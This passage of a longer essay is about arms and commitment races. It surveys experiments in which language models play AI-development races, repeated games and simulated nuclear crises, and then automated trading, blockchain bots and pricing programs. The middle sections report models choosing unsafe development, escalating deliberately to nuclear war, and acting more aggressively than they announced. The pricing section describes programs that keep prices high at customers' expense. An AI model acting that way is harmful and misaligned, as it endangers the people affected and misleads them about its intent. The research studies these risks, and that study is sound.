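An AI clever enough to be dangerous may still not be clever enough to stay out of such a race, although some people expect it would be. An agent may face the choice before it is clever enough to make it well, and being good at other problems does not guarantee that it will handle this one well. Its designers could also build in a bad commitment before they understand the danger.

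*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent should not simulate its rival until it has made its own commitment. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw and now defends a narrower claim, that the proposed solution might still keep two agents from losing everything when their demands overlap a little, such as 55 and 50 units out of 100. The author also notes that the solution depends on both sides thinking clearly about what to commit to, which limited agents in a hurry may not manage.

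An agent could also remove the reward for making greedy demands. Suppose it considers 50 units fair and shows its rival a program that accepts a demand for 80 only 62 per cent of the time. The greedy rival then gets 49.6 units on average, slightly less than if it had asked for 50. If the rival sincerely thinks 55 is fair and demands it, the program can accept 90 per cent of the time, so an honest disagreement leads to a fight only one time in ten. The program deters only a rival that reads and believes it before making its own demand.

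A compulsory delay would give agents time to inspect one another's commitments before they became binding. Agents could announce commitments that took effect only after, say, an hour, and withdraw them before then if they clashed. Each agent might still wait until the last minute, hoping the other would withdraw, so the rules would have to settle who decides last. Someone would also have to impose the delay on agents that preferred to bind themselves at once.

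## Experiments with competing programs and language models

Programs can enter an arms race just by learning to beat each other. In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the other team. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in over a ramp, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place first. The seekers then learned to get into shelters by riding across the floor on top of a box, which surprised the researchers. The hiders responded by locking every box, which was the last stage the researchers reported.

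### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, small programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last one running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write such programs, to see whether they would keep improving by fighting one another.

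Each run began with one program. The language model repeatedly rewrote candidate programs, and an automatic procedure kept those that performed best against the original. The best candidate became the first champion. In the next round, the language model had to produce a program that could compete against both the original and the champion. Each champion joined the list of opponents and stayed there unchanged in later rounds.

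Programs trained against a single opponent generally did poorly against the others. The researchers evolved one program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Between them, the evolved programs beat or tied with 283 of these opponents, but on average each one beat or tied with only 28 per cent.

Facing a growing list of opponents made the programs more versatile. In 96 longer runs, the average champion beat or tied with a larger share of unfamiliar human-written programs as the rounds went on, and one champion beat 80 per cent of them. Meanwhile, the champions' behaviour changed less from round to round. The kind of curve that Kumar and colleagues fitted shows the change slowing as much between rounds 10 and 100 as between rounds 1 and 10, so behaviour would take an enormous number of rounds to settle. The experiment's design explains part of the slowdown. The newest champion is one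 of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10, so each newcomer alters the contest less.

Later champions did not always beat earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three programs in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In every such cycle, the newest program loses to an older one. Programs that trained against up to ten previous champions formed 77 per cent fewer cycles than programs that trained against only the latest.

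A longer memory made progress steadier in Core War, whereas it tended to make play chaotic in Galla and Farmer's simulations. Both sides kept adjusting to each other in those simulations, but in Core War only the newest program adapted, and its opponents did not change.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a rival could learn by reading code. A simple statistical model that used only a program's text accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in how many human-written programs the program could beat or tie with. The model was predicting average strength, which is easier than predicting a program's next move.

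None of these programs could have stopped the race. If two programs survive to the end of a fight, each scores 1 point. If one crashes the other halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. The total is always 2, so the two can never both gain by holding back. Programs also could not grow beyond 100 instructions, and the researchers started each new round themselves. The results therefore show how skill develops in a contest that the competitors cannot stop, but not whether agents with a choice would enter one.

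### A development race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people that choice. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both companies chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

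From the fifth round on, the race had a one in five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they tied. A company that won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability equal to its share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A company that lost the race always kept its earlier payments.

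These rules create different games at different levels of risk. The table shows a company's average score if each side sticks to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two companies that race do slightly better than two that hold back, so racing is not wasteful. At 60 and 90 per cent, these two strategies form a stag hunt. But a company can also mix them. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the prize. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a company that does this has only a 6.7 per cent chance of losing everything and earns 103 points on average. The rules therefore reward getting slightly ahead and then playing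 Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People did not play Unsafe noticeably less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For someone who had just played Safe and was level with the rival, the rival's Unsafe move made the odds of playing Unsafe about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. Participants could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, so they did not have to guess them. Many may have been unwilling to let a rival pull ahead.

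The result that gives the paper its title is weaker. After a round in which both companies had played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.3 times higher for each step that a participant was behind. This result only just passes the usual statistical test, and no longer passes if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. After a round in which only the participant had played Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with participants who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race, and so the figures do not isolate the effect of a rival's last move.

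They also built a model in which people imitate strategies that earn more. When earnings strongly influence imitation, the model predicts Unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 2 per cent of the time at 90, according to a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse*. People showed no such drop. The model fits their behaviour best when earnings have almost no influence on imitation, so that people copy a strategy earning 10 points more than their own 52.5 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected if earnings had no influence.

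### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, repeats this race with seven language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. For three of Google's Gemini models, it ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Most of the seven are small, cheap versions, so they may be a poor guide to the most capable models.

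The averages don't show how each model responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. Its overall rate of 33 per cent suggests that it also avoided Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60 per cent. At each risk level, that choice gives two identical players the higher score in the table above, though only by 61 to 59 at the lowest risk. GPT-5 nano played Unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time at every risk level.

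People varied much more than any one model did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among the human players, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fit one of just two. An agent might therefore predict a known model better than it could predict a person, at least if it also knew the model's instructions.

Those instructions can greatly change how often a model makes Unsafe choices. The researchers used six descriptions of each company's executive in the prompt (the text given to a model before it acts), ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Without such a description, the most and least cautious models differed by 66 points.

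The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using two of OpenAI's models.

| Number of companies | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |
| 4 | 27% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe |
| 5 | 22% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

The danger did not rise steadily with the number of companies. But the payments in each round also changed with that number, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding a rival.

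In these larger races, being behind seemed to make GPT-5 nano take more risks. It played Unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in front. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, to 50 per cent in last place and 63 per cent in front. This is probably because Unsafe choices put a company in front, so the leaders include more of the companies that were already taking risks. The same effect makes the human results harder to interpret.

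A model may also choose a move without being able to follow the race. The researchers found that one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Newer and larger models may do far better, but if a model does not, its choice of Unsafe is little evidence of ambition or fear.

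### Repeated games with an uncertain end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the likely length of a repeated prisoner's dilemma by giving each match a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, up to a limit of 30 rounds. Each player scored 3 points if both showed restraint and 1 if both armed. If only one armed, it scored 5 and the other scored 0.

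Suppose the rival shows restraint until the player arms, and then arms for good. The average scores are as follows.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Restraint throughout | Arming throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Restraint is the better policy in the longer matches, and arming is better when the match will probably end at once.

Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two copies each of two language models. Every player played every other player, and those with the best average scores gained copies in the next phase at the expense of those with the worst. Across seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each.

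The language models nearly always survived. In explaining their moves, they often cited how long the match might last and what strategy the rival seemed to be following, but they used this information differently. Google's Gemini models exploited rivals that kept cooperating and retaliated against those that did not. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative and did badly when most of their rivals were hostile. In one tournament, Gemini overwhelmed all but one of the other strategies, including OpenAI's model. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which took part in only one tournament, was the quickest to forgive and still did better than OpenAI's model.

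One of Gemini's explanations shows how a misreading can keep a conflict going. In the fourth round of a match with a 25 per cent chance of ending each round, Gemini noted that its opponent had armed twice in three rounds. It decided to arm too, because the match might end soon and the opponent seemed likely to arm again. But the opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, so it had armed both times in response to Gemini's own hostile moves.

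Gemini had the full record of the match, so its mistake was in its model of the rival. It was also wrong about the horizon. Even if it had armed in the previous round as well, returning to restraint would have earned about 9.3 points on average over the rest of the match, compared with 5.6 for arming throughout.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each version of the tournament only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. The models were also fairly small, even by 2025 standards. How well a cooperative model did depended heavily on which opponents it faced. This may be the more lasting finding, because an owner who deploys an agent can rarely choose its rivals.

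### When bidders spend less

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies a contest that resembles a small arms race. Two agents bid for a resource, and each pays its bid and receives a share in proportion to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 points to each agent, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium, get half the resource and make a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes 0.9. However, either agent can then gain by raising its bid. If it bids about 0.35 while its rival stays at 0.1, it makes 1.2 and the rival makes about 0.35.

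Yao and colleagues report that agents running on Google's Gemini Pro tended to cooperate instead of settling at the equilibrium, but moved to the equilibrium when instructed to maximise their profit in the current round. In a similar game about how much to produce, agents instructed to maximise their profit over many rounds changed their behaviour slowly, and where they ended up depended on where they started.

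The agents settled near the best joint result when their prompt gave them a plan. It explained that everyone would profit if all bids fell together, and advised them to bid below the equilibrium as a signal, match a rival's low bid and punish a rival that took advantage. The agents could follow this plan without talking to one another, but the experiment does not show that they would have thought of it themselves.

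Knowing who had bid what became important when there were more bidders. Larger groups came close to the best joint result if each agent could see every other agent's bid, but not if it saw only the total, because it then couldn't tell who had raised a bid. The agents' written reasoning also showed that they gave less weight to the group's profit when they didn't know how many rivals they had, because they couldn't estimate that profit.

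An agent that did not know how much a rival valued the resource made the crude assumption that both valued it equally. It trusted this estimate less when the results contradicted it. The assumption works well between similar agents and badly between very different ones.

Ending a bidding arms race is also a form of collusion. Lower bids save the bidders money at the expense of whoever sells the resource, just as sellers' pricing programs can raise profits at customers' expense by keeping prices high.

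### Simulated nuclear crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises and recorded what each model expected its rival to do. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. They played 18 games against one another, and each played one more against a copy of itself.

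Each turn, both models forecast the rival's next action, announced an action of their own, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Neither saw the other's current choice. They chose from 30 options that Payne described to them in words. For his own analysis, he scored these from −95 (complete surrender) through 0 (a return to the starting position) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war), with the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield starting at 450.

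Forecasts of the rival's action missed by the following amounts.

| Model | Average size of the error | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | expected 6 points too much aggression |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | expected 43 points too little aggression |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | expected 55 points too much aggression |

These averages are only a rough guide, because a point means different things at different levels of the scale. An error of 80 points could mean confusing a return to the starting position with a major conventional offensive, but near the top of the scale, 80 points is less than the gap between a nuclear threat and a final nuclear warning.

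The worst errors came in games with a deadline. In one, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn and thought its rival, GPT-5.2, was losing its resolve. Claude expected a nuclear demonstration, worth 250 points, but GPT-5.2 chose a full nuclear threat, worth 850, and won. Claude had based its forecast on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, which was a poor guide to how it would act near the deadline.

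Another apparent failure was partly bad luck. Payne added random accidents that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model knew about the accident. On the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, but an accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini had judged GPT-5.2's intention fairly well, but even a perfect understanding of its rival would not have let it predict the accident.

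### Whether misjudgement or intent drove escalation

Most of the escalation seems to have been deliberate. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. It went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time in the middle of the scale and 60 per cent of the time near the top. In its private reasoning, it often accepted the danger in order to win. Threats rarely led a rival to de-escalate. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side became less aggressive only a quarter of the time.

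GPT-5.2 often expected more restraint than it met, and in games without a deadline it usually held back and lost. This misjudgement made it less aggressive, the opposite of what happens in a security dilemma. Other games did show signs of a security dilemma. In one against Gemini, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it stepped back. In another, against a copy of itself, Claude recognised a dangerous spiral but escalated sharply anyway to avoid looking weak.

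All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of all-out war, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. One of those two actions was a campaign of nuclear strikes against military targets.

Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything its rivals did. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. But Payne used different stories for the two kinds of game, which may explain part of the change. The pattern resembles the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round.

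The choice of opponent also affected how far a crisis escalated. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same crisis, fighting reached 575 on Payne's scale, and when Claude played Gemini it reached 850. Predictability did not always prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude rated each other's word as highly credible but still crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn.

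The design pushed the models towards conflict. Every game ended with a winner, and some of the prompts said that the opportunity might not come again. No model used any of the eight options for conceding, even when it was losing. That could reflect the models' training, as Payne suggests, but it could also reflect the design, because a concession may look like only a way to lose when somebody has to win. The models' written reasons are also imperfect evidence of intent, because they may not be what produced the choices.

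### From a few players to many deployed agents

The experiments agree most closely on what happens near the end of the game. In Payne's crises, agents showed less restraint as a deadline approached. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that bidders gave less weight to the group's profit in their reasoning as the last round approached. These results support the earlier point that a known ending undermines cooperation.

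There is less agreement about how models treat rivals. In the development race, the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The distance between the companies was a better predictor for GPT-5 nano, as was the level of risk for two Gemini models. Richardson's equations require a single number for how strongly each side reacts to the other. These results suggest that this number would differ between models and could change with a new version or prompt.

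A model's developer is also a poor predictor of its behaviour. Gemini models were aggressive in the tournaments, the crises and the development race, but agents running on Gemini Pro kept their bids low once Yao and colleagues had explained the advantages. Owners will write most of the instructions for deployed agents, so competition among owners may affect the agents' behaviour more than any tendency the models show in a laboratory. None of these experiments included competition among owners.

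An experiment can reveal a wasteful arms race only if both sides could gain from restraint. Restraint offered no such gain in Core War and little in Payne's crises or the lowest-risk development race. The prisoner's dilemma, the bidding game and the riskier development races are better tests. Of these, only the bidding game let agents keep raising their effort. The others offered only two actions, so their results cannot show whether a race would hold steady or keep escalating.

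Most of the contests also had just two sides. The 24 players in the tournaments met in pairs, and the larger development races pitted copies of one model against each other. The experiments therefore do not show whether agents react to all their rivals or only to the strongest, which makes a large difference in the models of escalation. An experimenter could test this by adding rivals while keeping the payoffs the same, and measuring how much an agent's effort rises when one rival spends more.

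Almost no experiments have tested what happens when players learn of a rival's move late. In the development race, the tournaments and the crises, players learned their rival's move as soon as the round ended. Payne's hidden accidents concealed a rival's intention, and Yao and colleagues' totals concealed who had made each bid, but neither delayed the information players received. An experimenter could reveal each move three rounds late and see whether a truce survives.

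## Automated traders and pricing programs in real markets

Programs have traded against one another on stock exchanges for more than two decades, and trading firms have spent heavily over that time to react slightly sooner than their rivals. Some programs that set prices for shops and petrol stations seem to have stopped undercutting one another, although nobody instructed them to.

### The race to react first

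High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Many post standing offers on an exchange to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. When news changes what the share is worth, those offers are briefly out of date. Suppose a firm is offering to sell at £10.00 when the price on another exchange jumps to £10.03. The firm's program sends a cancellation while five rival programs send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages in order of arrival, so unless the cancellation arrives first, a rival buys at £10.00 and the firm loses 3 pence a share. Traders call this kind of purchase latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a message arrives.

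All six programs receive the same news and can work out what the others will try to do, so none would benefit from a better model of its rivals.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that follow the same index of 500 large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When one price moves before the other, a trader can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one. The median profitable gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 by 2011, but the profit on a typical gap stayed about the same, as Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Budish and colleagues estimated that the gaps between these two products alone were worth about $75 million a year.

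Firms paid a great deal to save a few milliseconds. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and followed a straighter route than earlier ones. It cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster still, because signals travel faster through air than through glass.

Ordinary exchange records leave out the losers of these races, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies, including failed orders and cancellations. The data contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

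The average company among the largest 100 had 537 races a day in its shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, enough time for light to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of all trading in these companies' shares.

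The average race was worth only about £2, but 537 races a day add up to more than £1,000 for one company's shares. About a fifth of races were unprofitable, judged by the price one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost £42 for every £1 million traded, and that eliminating them would reduce investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. Assuming that other markets resemble London's, they estimate that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's share markets. Even so, the switch from human traders to computers has made trading cheaper overall.

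### Why matching every gain did not end the race

Suppose latency arbitrage in a market is worth £100 a day, and four equally fast firms win £25 each. A faster link becomes available for £15 a day. The first firm to buy it wins every race and keeps £85 after paying for it. The other three get nothing until they buy it too. Once all four have it, each wins £25 again but keeps only £10. All four would be better off if nobody had bought the link, but each does better by buying it whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the firms would buy the link even if they could foresee one another's actions perfectly.

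Suppose four firms compete for a prize of £100 a day, and each already spends £15 a day on a fast link. If all four bought an even faster link for another £15 a day, each would win £25 and spend £30, so one would have to leave. The remaining three would each win about £33 and keep about £3. Together they would spend £90 of the £100 prize on speed. In the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim, firms keep entering the race until their total spending on speed equals the whole prize.

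The prize depends on how often and how far prices jump, so it does not shrink as the firms get faster. This is why price gaps between Chicago and New York came to last much less time without becoming less profitable. The prize also limits spending on speed, since firms that spend more than the prize lose money. Spending therefore stays steady, even though each new piece of equipment makes the previous one obsolete.

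The London data also help show whether competitors that hold back fall behind. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races and made about 80 per cent of the trades that took advantage of an out-of-date offer, but they had posted only 42 per cent of those offers. Slower firms and investors had posted the rest. In an appendix, Aquilina and colleagues show that slow firms in the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim can break even with the same gap between buying and selling prices as fast firms, although they lose every race over their own offers. A firm can therefore opt out of the race and survive, but investors pay for the races because the gap has to cover these losses.

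Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at a single price. A firm that was 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second of that interval, which would happen one time in 10,000. Otherwise, both firms' orders would be in the same batch and the better price would win. Exchanges have a reason to resist this change, because they sell the racing firms direct data feeds and space for their computers near the exchange's own.

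### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Programs that react to one another's trades can also make a market collapse. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the American regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC).

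At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could instead have arranged a single large trade, passed the job to a broker or managed the sale itself.

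High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. But their programs hold only small positions, so the traders soon resold them, often to one another. The official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), called this a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds before trading stopped, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

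The selling program responded to this extra trading by selling faster. If other programs passed 10,000 contracts back and forth in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 more in the next, even if no new buyer had appeared. The contract's price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

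At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard was meant to stop forced sales from setting off more forced sales and moving the price too far. Traders could place, change and cancel orders during the halt, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it does every morning, and the price stabilised and began to recover. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

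The halt worked much like one round of the batch trading that Budish, Cramton and Shim recommend. For five seconds, traders could gain nothing by arriving first, and buyers who had held back had time to place orders. But the halt applied only to the futures contract. Prices of many individual shares and funds kept falling after 2:45, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. American regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

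This was a failure of crisis stability, because a trader that expected others to sell had a reason to sell first. It did not require panic or aggression from the fastest programs. Kirilenko and colleagues compared high-frequency traders' behaviour during the crash with their behaviour over the previous three days and found that the relationship between their holdings and price changes had stayed the same. It changed for a slower group of traders who also bought and resold contracts within the day. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000. With buyers scarce, the fast programs' usual behaviour, which was harmless when there were plenty of buyers, made the crash worse.

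Researchers still disagree about how much the fund contributed to the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would trade immediately, but a later study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this kind. In 2015, American authorities also accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders, but they may have played only a small part in the crash.

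### Bots that bid to go first

On a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, programs can pay to have their transactions processed first. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adds a block of transactions every few seconds. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order of its transactions and usually puts those with the highest fees first. If two exchanges on Ethereum offer the same digital coin at different prices, the first program to trade on the difference takes all the profit.

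*Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), by Philip Daian and colleagues, documented how bots competed for these profits in what it called priority gas auctions. Gas is Ethereum's unit of computing work. Pending transactions were public, so a bot could see a rival's bid and raise its own before the next block. Suppose a price difference is worth $100, the first bid is $1, and each new bid has to be an eighth higher than the last. The bid passes $100 after forty raises, which programs can make in seconds. Losing bots also paid a fee if their failed transactions were included in the block, so the contest partly resembled the all-pay auction described earlier.

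These bots could observe one another almost immediately, but they still bid aggressively because each auction lasted only until the next block and a bot that held back lost the prize. The bidding could also endanger the blockchain. If reordering an old block earned more than adding a new one, whoever assembled blocks could profit by rewriting recent history, which would undermine trust in the record.

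In 2021, a research organisation called Flashbots introduced private auctions for places in a block. Bots sent sealed bids, so they could no longer respond to one another's. Losing transactions stayed out of the block and cost nothing. The auctions removed much of the congestion, but bots still bid away much of their profit. The winning bids transfer money to whoever assembles or approves the block, whereas building a $300 million cable uses labour and materials that could have gone elsewhere.

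The problem returned on newer, cheaper blockchains. In *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025), Flashbots reported that bots seeking price differences were using more than half of the computing capacity on some of these networks while paying a much smaller share of the fees. On many of these networks, bots cannot see pending transactions, so they send many transactions that each check for an opportunity when executed. Most find none and stop.

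This can be profitable even though nearly every attempt fails. If an attempt costs 1 cent and has a one in 50 chance of earning $1, it brings in 2 cents on average. If the network adds capacity and the fee drops to a tenth of a cent, even an attempt with a one in 500 chance becomes worthwhile. Bots can therefore fill much of the new capacity with failed attempts. Poor observation causes this waste, because a bot that could see an opportunity in advance would need to send only one transaction.

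Flashbots favours explicit auctions as a remedy, but their results depend on their design. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used to process transactions in order of arrival, which rewarded speed. In April 2025, it began auctioning a head start of a fifth of a second, with each auction covering one minute. In *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, Johnnatan Messias and Christof Ferreira Torres (2025) found that two bidders won more than 90 per cent of these auctions over the first few months, and that about 22 per cent of the transactions sent with the head start still failed.

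### Programs that learn to keep prices high

For sellers that compete on price, cutting a price is like arming in the prisoner's dilemma, because it wins customers from a rival but leaves both sellers with less profit if the rival follows. However, customers are worse off when sellers refrain from cutting prices, and competition authorities try to prevent such restraint.

Programs can push prices up without learning anything. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program seemed to set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's program at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened. The two rules, each of which looked reasonable to its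 owner, together produced the kind of runaway escalation that Richardson's equations describe.

Programs that learn can reach high prices in a less obvious way. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where a situation was the set of prices that all sellers had charged in the previous round. After each round, it updated the score of the price it had just used:

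new score = (1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the new situation)

Here *w* sets how quickly the program learns, and *δ* is the weight it gives to profit one round later. Take *w* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.95. If a price has an old score of 50, earns 3, and leads to a situation whose best score is 60, its new score is 51. The programs tried prices at random very often at first, then less and less.

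Nobody told these programs to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices. When two of them competed, their profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to what a monopolist would earn. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. The forced cut was usually unprofitable.

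The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma show why such a response can sustain high prices. Suppose each seller earns 3 a round when both prices are high. A seller that undercuts earns 4 that round, then both earn 1 for two rounds of price war before prices recover. When *δ* is 0.95, keeping the price high is worth 60 in total and undercutting about 57. When *δ* is 0.35, the values are 4.62 and 4.67, so undercutting is slightly better. A Q-learning program does not calculate this in advance, but after enough rounds its scores can reflect the same comparison. In the simulations, profits also fell sharply when the programs gave much less weight to the future.

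Critics have questioned whether these programs learn to punish price cuts. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. The first kind often reached high prices, while the second came close to the competitive level. This fits the earlier result for Galla and Farmer's learning rule, which also updates every action and can lead to almost constant arming in the prisoner's dilemma.

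A program that updates only the score of the price it has just charged can keep prices high by mistake. Suppose two sellers have both been charging a low price, so its score has fallen towards 1, while an early trial left the high price with a score of 2. If both switch to the high price at about the same time, each earns 3 and stays there. Neither discovers that the low price would now earn 4, because neither tries it any more. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, likewise argue that high prices can result from too little experimentation. If they are right, a seller whose program kept experimenting could end the high prices.

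Learning is also slow. Calvano and colleagues' programs took several hundred thousand rounds on average to settle. Running 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years at one price change a day, or about a year at one a minute. Sellers could train their programs in a simulation first, but a program trained against a simulated rival might not cooperate with a real one that behaves differently.

### Petrol stations and online shops

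The best-known evidence from an actual market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software advertised as able to learn became widely available around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing suddenly changed in ways that suggested a program had taken over, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

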